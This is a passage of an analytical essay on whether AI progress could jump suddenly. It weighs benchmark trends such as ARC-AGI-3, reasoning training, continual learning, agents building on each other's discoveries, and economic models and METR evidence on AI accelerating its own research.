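Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen much more sharply. This test gives a system simple, unfamiliar computer games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at the start of September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of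 levels. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling it a "meaningful step change in frontier-model performance".

Epoch AI's index showed no such step. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024. Adding 14 points a year gives 166.7 for September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167.

Both results can be right, because a task with many steps magnifies small improvements. Suppose a game takes 50 steps in a row and any mistake ends it:

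| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing the game |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |

The mistake rate falls tenfold between the top and bottom rows. If it fell by the same proportion each month, the score would barely rise at first and then rise quickly. The real test also scores how efficiently a system acts, and most of its games allow some mistakes, so this is only a rough picture.

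Test designers add to the effect by choosing tasks that current systems fail, since a test that every system passes is useless. Scores on new tests therefore start near zero and can still rise steeply, while scores on older tests are close to their maximum and can hardly move. An index that combines many tests includes both kinds. If the steep rises come at different times, the index can climb steadily even though hardly any single test does.

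The ARC-AGI-3 result still matters. Learning an unfamiliar game from scratch is closer to general ability than what most tests measure, and AI systems went from unusable to very good at it within six months. But one ability becoming useful is a much smaller change than the leap in premise 3, which covered nearly everything humans do.

### Reasoning as a missing piece

For the design version, learned reasoning is the best example of a missing piece that developers have already found. OpenAI's o1 models, released from September 2024, were the first well-known models to have it. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train them to work through a problem at length before answering. The method works best on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming.

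Epoch AI links the faster progress on several of its measures to these models. It finds that their performance made a one-off jump and is also improving two to three times as fast as that of other models. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if a missing piece had been added, and it appeared without a thousandfold increase in model size.

The jump was small by historical standards. The best reasoning model's score rose 6 points between September and December 2024, from 136.6 to 142.7. Even if the whole gain counts as sudden, it equals one year of progress at the rate of models without reasoning training, whereas AI Impacts looked for discontinuities equal to at least ten years of progress. The steeper trend has mattered far more, adding an extra 8 points a year, or 16 over two years.

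Epoch AI also warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Reasoning training may therefore have improved some kinds of thinking far more than others, whereas the human threshold in premise 3 is supposed to have made progress possible in many fields at once.

### Memory and continual learning

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that something may "click" once developers fix AI systems' weak memory and continuous learning. ARC-AGI-3 has provided a rough test of the short-term part of this idea.

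A harness is the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it retains between requests, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model saves. It scored 99.9% with a second harness that also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The cost also fell, from $26,000 to $19,000, presumably because the model repeated less work.

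OpenAI had already seen a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard got past the first level. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six. Nobody had retrained the model, so it must already have had most of the ability it needed.

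This supports Yudkowsky and Soares, at least on a small scale. A system can have nearly everything a task requires and still fail until someone supplies the last part. However, these settings only help a model remember what happened earlier in the same game, not learn lessons from one game and use them in the next.

A simple way to make lessons last is to let a model keep notes. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues (2025) gave models a file in which they could save useful methods while working through a series of problems. In the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from four numbers, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 10% to 99% after it found a short computer program that could solve the puzzles, saved it and reused it. This large gain came from a single discovery, which was useful only for that kind of puzzle.

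Notes become unwieldy as they accumulate, and a person who has practised a skill doesn't have to look it up each time. For a model to retain a skill this way, its parameters would have to change after release, and training on new material tends to damage what the model already knows. Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) found that after ordinary training on new facts, a model's score on an older set of questions fell by 89%. When they changed only the few memory slots most relevant to the new facts, the model learned just as much and its score fell by 11%.

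Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write study notes on a passage and then train on them. After training on the passage alone, the model answered 33.5% of questions correctly. After the team rewarded it for writing more useful notes, it trained on those notes and answered 47% correctly without seeing the passage again. It still tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones.

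Continual learning is a better candidate for a remaining threshold than reasoning, since people have it from birth and current models have only partial substitutes. But researchers can reduce forgetting gradually. A sudden leap in general ability would require these gains to have little combined effect until the last one arrived, as happened with the settings in ARC-AGI-3.

### Agents that learn from earlier agents

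The culture version would predict a leap when AI agents begin to build on each other's discoveries without people selecting and teaching. Researchers have produced small examples. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024), Jonathan Cook, Chris Lu and colleagues trained agents in simple artificial worlds, where they had to memorise a sequence, visit goals in the right order or find a short route between cities. Each generation could watch the previous one for part of its life and then had to continue alone.

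Experiments with AI agents have tested two kinds of inheritance. In one, an agent kept its parameters fixed and picked up knowledge during an episode, roughly as a person learns facts. In the other, each generation trained a new network alongside an older one, which is more like acquiring a skill. With a suitable balance between copying and independent exploration, later generations outperformed both earlier ones and agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. This fits the view that accumulation needs invention as well as faithful copying, but the simulated worlds were too small to show whether improvement would continue indefinitely.

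Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) had language models play a cooperation game. Twelve agents repeatedly decided how much of their money to give to another player, who received twice that amount. After each generation, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents saw the survivors' strategies before forming their own. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative and ended up better off than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o agents. Results also varied a good deal between groups using the same model. Whether a culture improved therefore depended on modest differences between models and partly on chance. One would expect this near a break-even point, but an experiment with three models can't locate one.

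In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which programming agents rewrite their own code. At each step it picked an agent from an archive, had it modify itself, tested the result and added the new version to the archive if it still worked. After 80 steps, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on one set of real programming problems and from 14% to 31% on another test. The archive mattered because some changes that brought little benefit at first led to better ones later.

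The language model behind these agents never changed; only its tools and working methods improved, much as human technology grew after farming began while brains stayed about the same. The gain was only two- or threefold, and researchers had chosen the problems and supplied an automatic test of every new agent. The ratchet therefore works in AI systems when a computer can test the results, but it is much less clear whether it works without such tests. An August 2026 investigation by METR described a large population of AI agents sharing messages and files, but sharing alone is not evidence that their knowledge improves from one generation to the next.

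Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans (2025) doubt that we should think of large AI models as minds approaching a threshold. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they compare the models to writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A language model summarises and reorganises an enormous amount of human writing. On this view, it may change society as much as printing did, but it is part of human culture and not a new participant in it.

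This is a good description of a model trained only to predict human text. It fits less well once a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the model can then find methods that nobody wrote down. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Farrell and colleagues could reply that the proof recombined techniques from human mathematicians, but much human invention is recombination too. Their account better describes what happens after a discovery. AI discoveries mostly become part of a culture that humans maintain, because people still choose most of the problems and decide which results are worth keeping.

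### When AI speeds up AI research

Economists have proposed an equivalent of Fermi's *k* for AI research, though nobody has one for language or memory. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI research would reach "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed.

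They work with elasticities, which give the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power developers need to train a model of a given ability. Let:

- *a* be how strongly existing efficiency affects the pace of further improvement, which is below 1 if good ideas get harder to find
- *b* be how strongly the ability of AI systems affects the pace of improvement
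- *c* be how strongly efficiency affects the ability of AI systems

The acceleration sustains itself if *a* + *bc* is greater than 1. With invented values of *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5, the total is 0.7, so progress would slow down without more people or computing power. If AI systems became more helpful in research and *b* rose to 1.5, the total would be 1.05 and progress would speed up by itself. As long as *a* is below 1, the same condition can take the form of a single quantity that has to exceed 1:

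*k* = *bc* / (1 − *a*)

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for AI to drive its own acceleration, each additional point on Epoch AI's index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since companies released coding agents is 9%, which makes *k* about 0.6. So AI had not yet reached that threshold, but they found that its effect on research had been growing.

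As in a nuclear pile, feedback can have a large effect below the critical point. In a simplified version of their model, if people and computing power keep growing at a steady rate, feedback eventually multiplies the growth of efficiency by the same 1/(1 − *k*), or 2.5 at *k* = 0.6. Research could therefore more than double in speed without crossing the threshold.

A rise of *k* above 1 might not last either. Suppose that training has two parts that each use half the computing power, and AI helps to improve only one of them. If that part comes to need a tenth as much computing power, the total falls by 45%. If it needs only a thousandth as much, the total still falls by slightly less than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven help to cause growth spurts. They also distinguish abilities useful for improving algorithms from broader ones that matter to the economy, since the narrow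 ones could accelerate without the broader ones.

The value of 0.6 is uncertain. Writing for METR (2026), two of the economists called the calibration very loose and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The value depends on which published estimate of efficiency gains is used. For the whole training process, one estimate is 3.5-fold a year and another is tenfold. On the logarithmic scale that the formula uses, the second is 1.8 times the first, so a *k* of 0.6 based on the lower estimate would become 1.1 with the higher one if nothing else changed.

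For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, progress rose from about 15 points a year to about 29.

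The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. That counts against the size version as an explanation of recent progress. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research caused about 80% of the speed-up, mostly by helping people rather than working alone. A hiring spree, new data or a breakthrough might have started it, but Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that these can't explain why it has lasted.

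Outsiders can do little to check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much". Staff had estimated in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Including other companies' models lowers the increase on the index from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. The lower figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and then caught up.

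The speed-up could also be a single jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone fit one jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos with little other change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. Alternatively, some change in late 2025 may have raised the pace to a new, steady level. METR's figures fit both this explanation and a loop in which each gain speeds up the next.

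AI systems seem to be improving more slowly at real work than on tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data on the length of real internal tasks that its systems complete 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far less than forecasters had projected from METR's charts. Naam's argument is about usefulness in messy work, while METR measured well-specified tasks, so both can be right. If both are, the acceleration is closer to the narrow kind that Cunningham and colleagues describe, and would have less effect on power than on test scores.

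### What smooth progress can show

A steady trend is weaker evidence against a threshold than it seems, because progress would also be steady in a world where AI had not reached the threshold yet. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that a threshold lies ahead. The table applies Bayes' rule separately to three possible observations, with invented probabilities:

| Observation | Probability if there is a threshold | Probability if there is none | New chance of a threshold |
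|---|---|---|---|
| One more year on trend | 0.90 | 0.95 | 29% |
| No leap in six of the ten triplings in size where one might occur | 0.40 | 1.00 | 15% |
| Research feedback that climbs steadily towards *k* = 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 56% |

One more year of smooth progress is very weak evidence against a leap. Smooth progress is informative only when it covers a range where a leap might have happened, as the six triplings from GPT-2 to GPT-4 did. Someone who thought in 2019 that a leap was equally likely at any of the next ten triplings should have become much more doubtful by 2023. That record gives no reason for doubt to anyone who always expected the leap just beyond the largest existing model, but no smooth record could count against that view.

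The speed of progress is not a reliable sign of whether AI improvement has become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that feedback can start to amplify itself before progress visibly accelerates, just as the reaction in a nuclear pile grows slowly at first when its multiplication factor *k* is barely above 1. Rapid progress can also come from a productive research programme without self-amplification. In the model, improvements shared between companies can push the whole industry past the critical point even when no single company has passed it.

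Measuring the feedback directly would be more useful. That requires knowing how much each new model speeds up research, how much of an improvement carries over to the next model, how long each round of development takes and how quickly further progress gets harder. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish what share of technical advances comes from AI and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. They found no data on the last of these. With several reliable values of *k* over time, researchers could extrapolate the trend towards 1, as reactor operators do.

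Testing the design and culture versions requires experiments. Developers could give the same model better lasting memory and test whether it improves on unrelated tasks or only on the kind it practised. They could also let generations of agents work on problems without an automatic judge, and count how many useful improvements each discovery leads to. If the average rose above one and stayed there across many fields, AI culture would have begun to accumulate the way human culture did.

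The index should soon help to show whether Anthropic's speedup was a single step or a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. If the company's pace stays at its new level, its progress in 2027 will equal about two years' worth at the old rate, or roughly 30 points. If there is a loop, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects four to five years' worth in that year, or 60 to 75 points.
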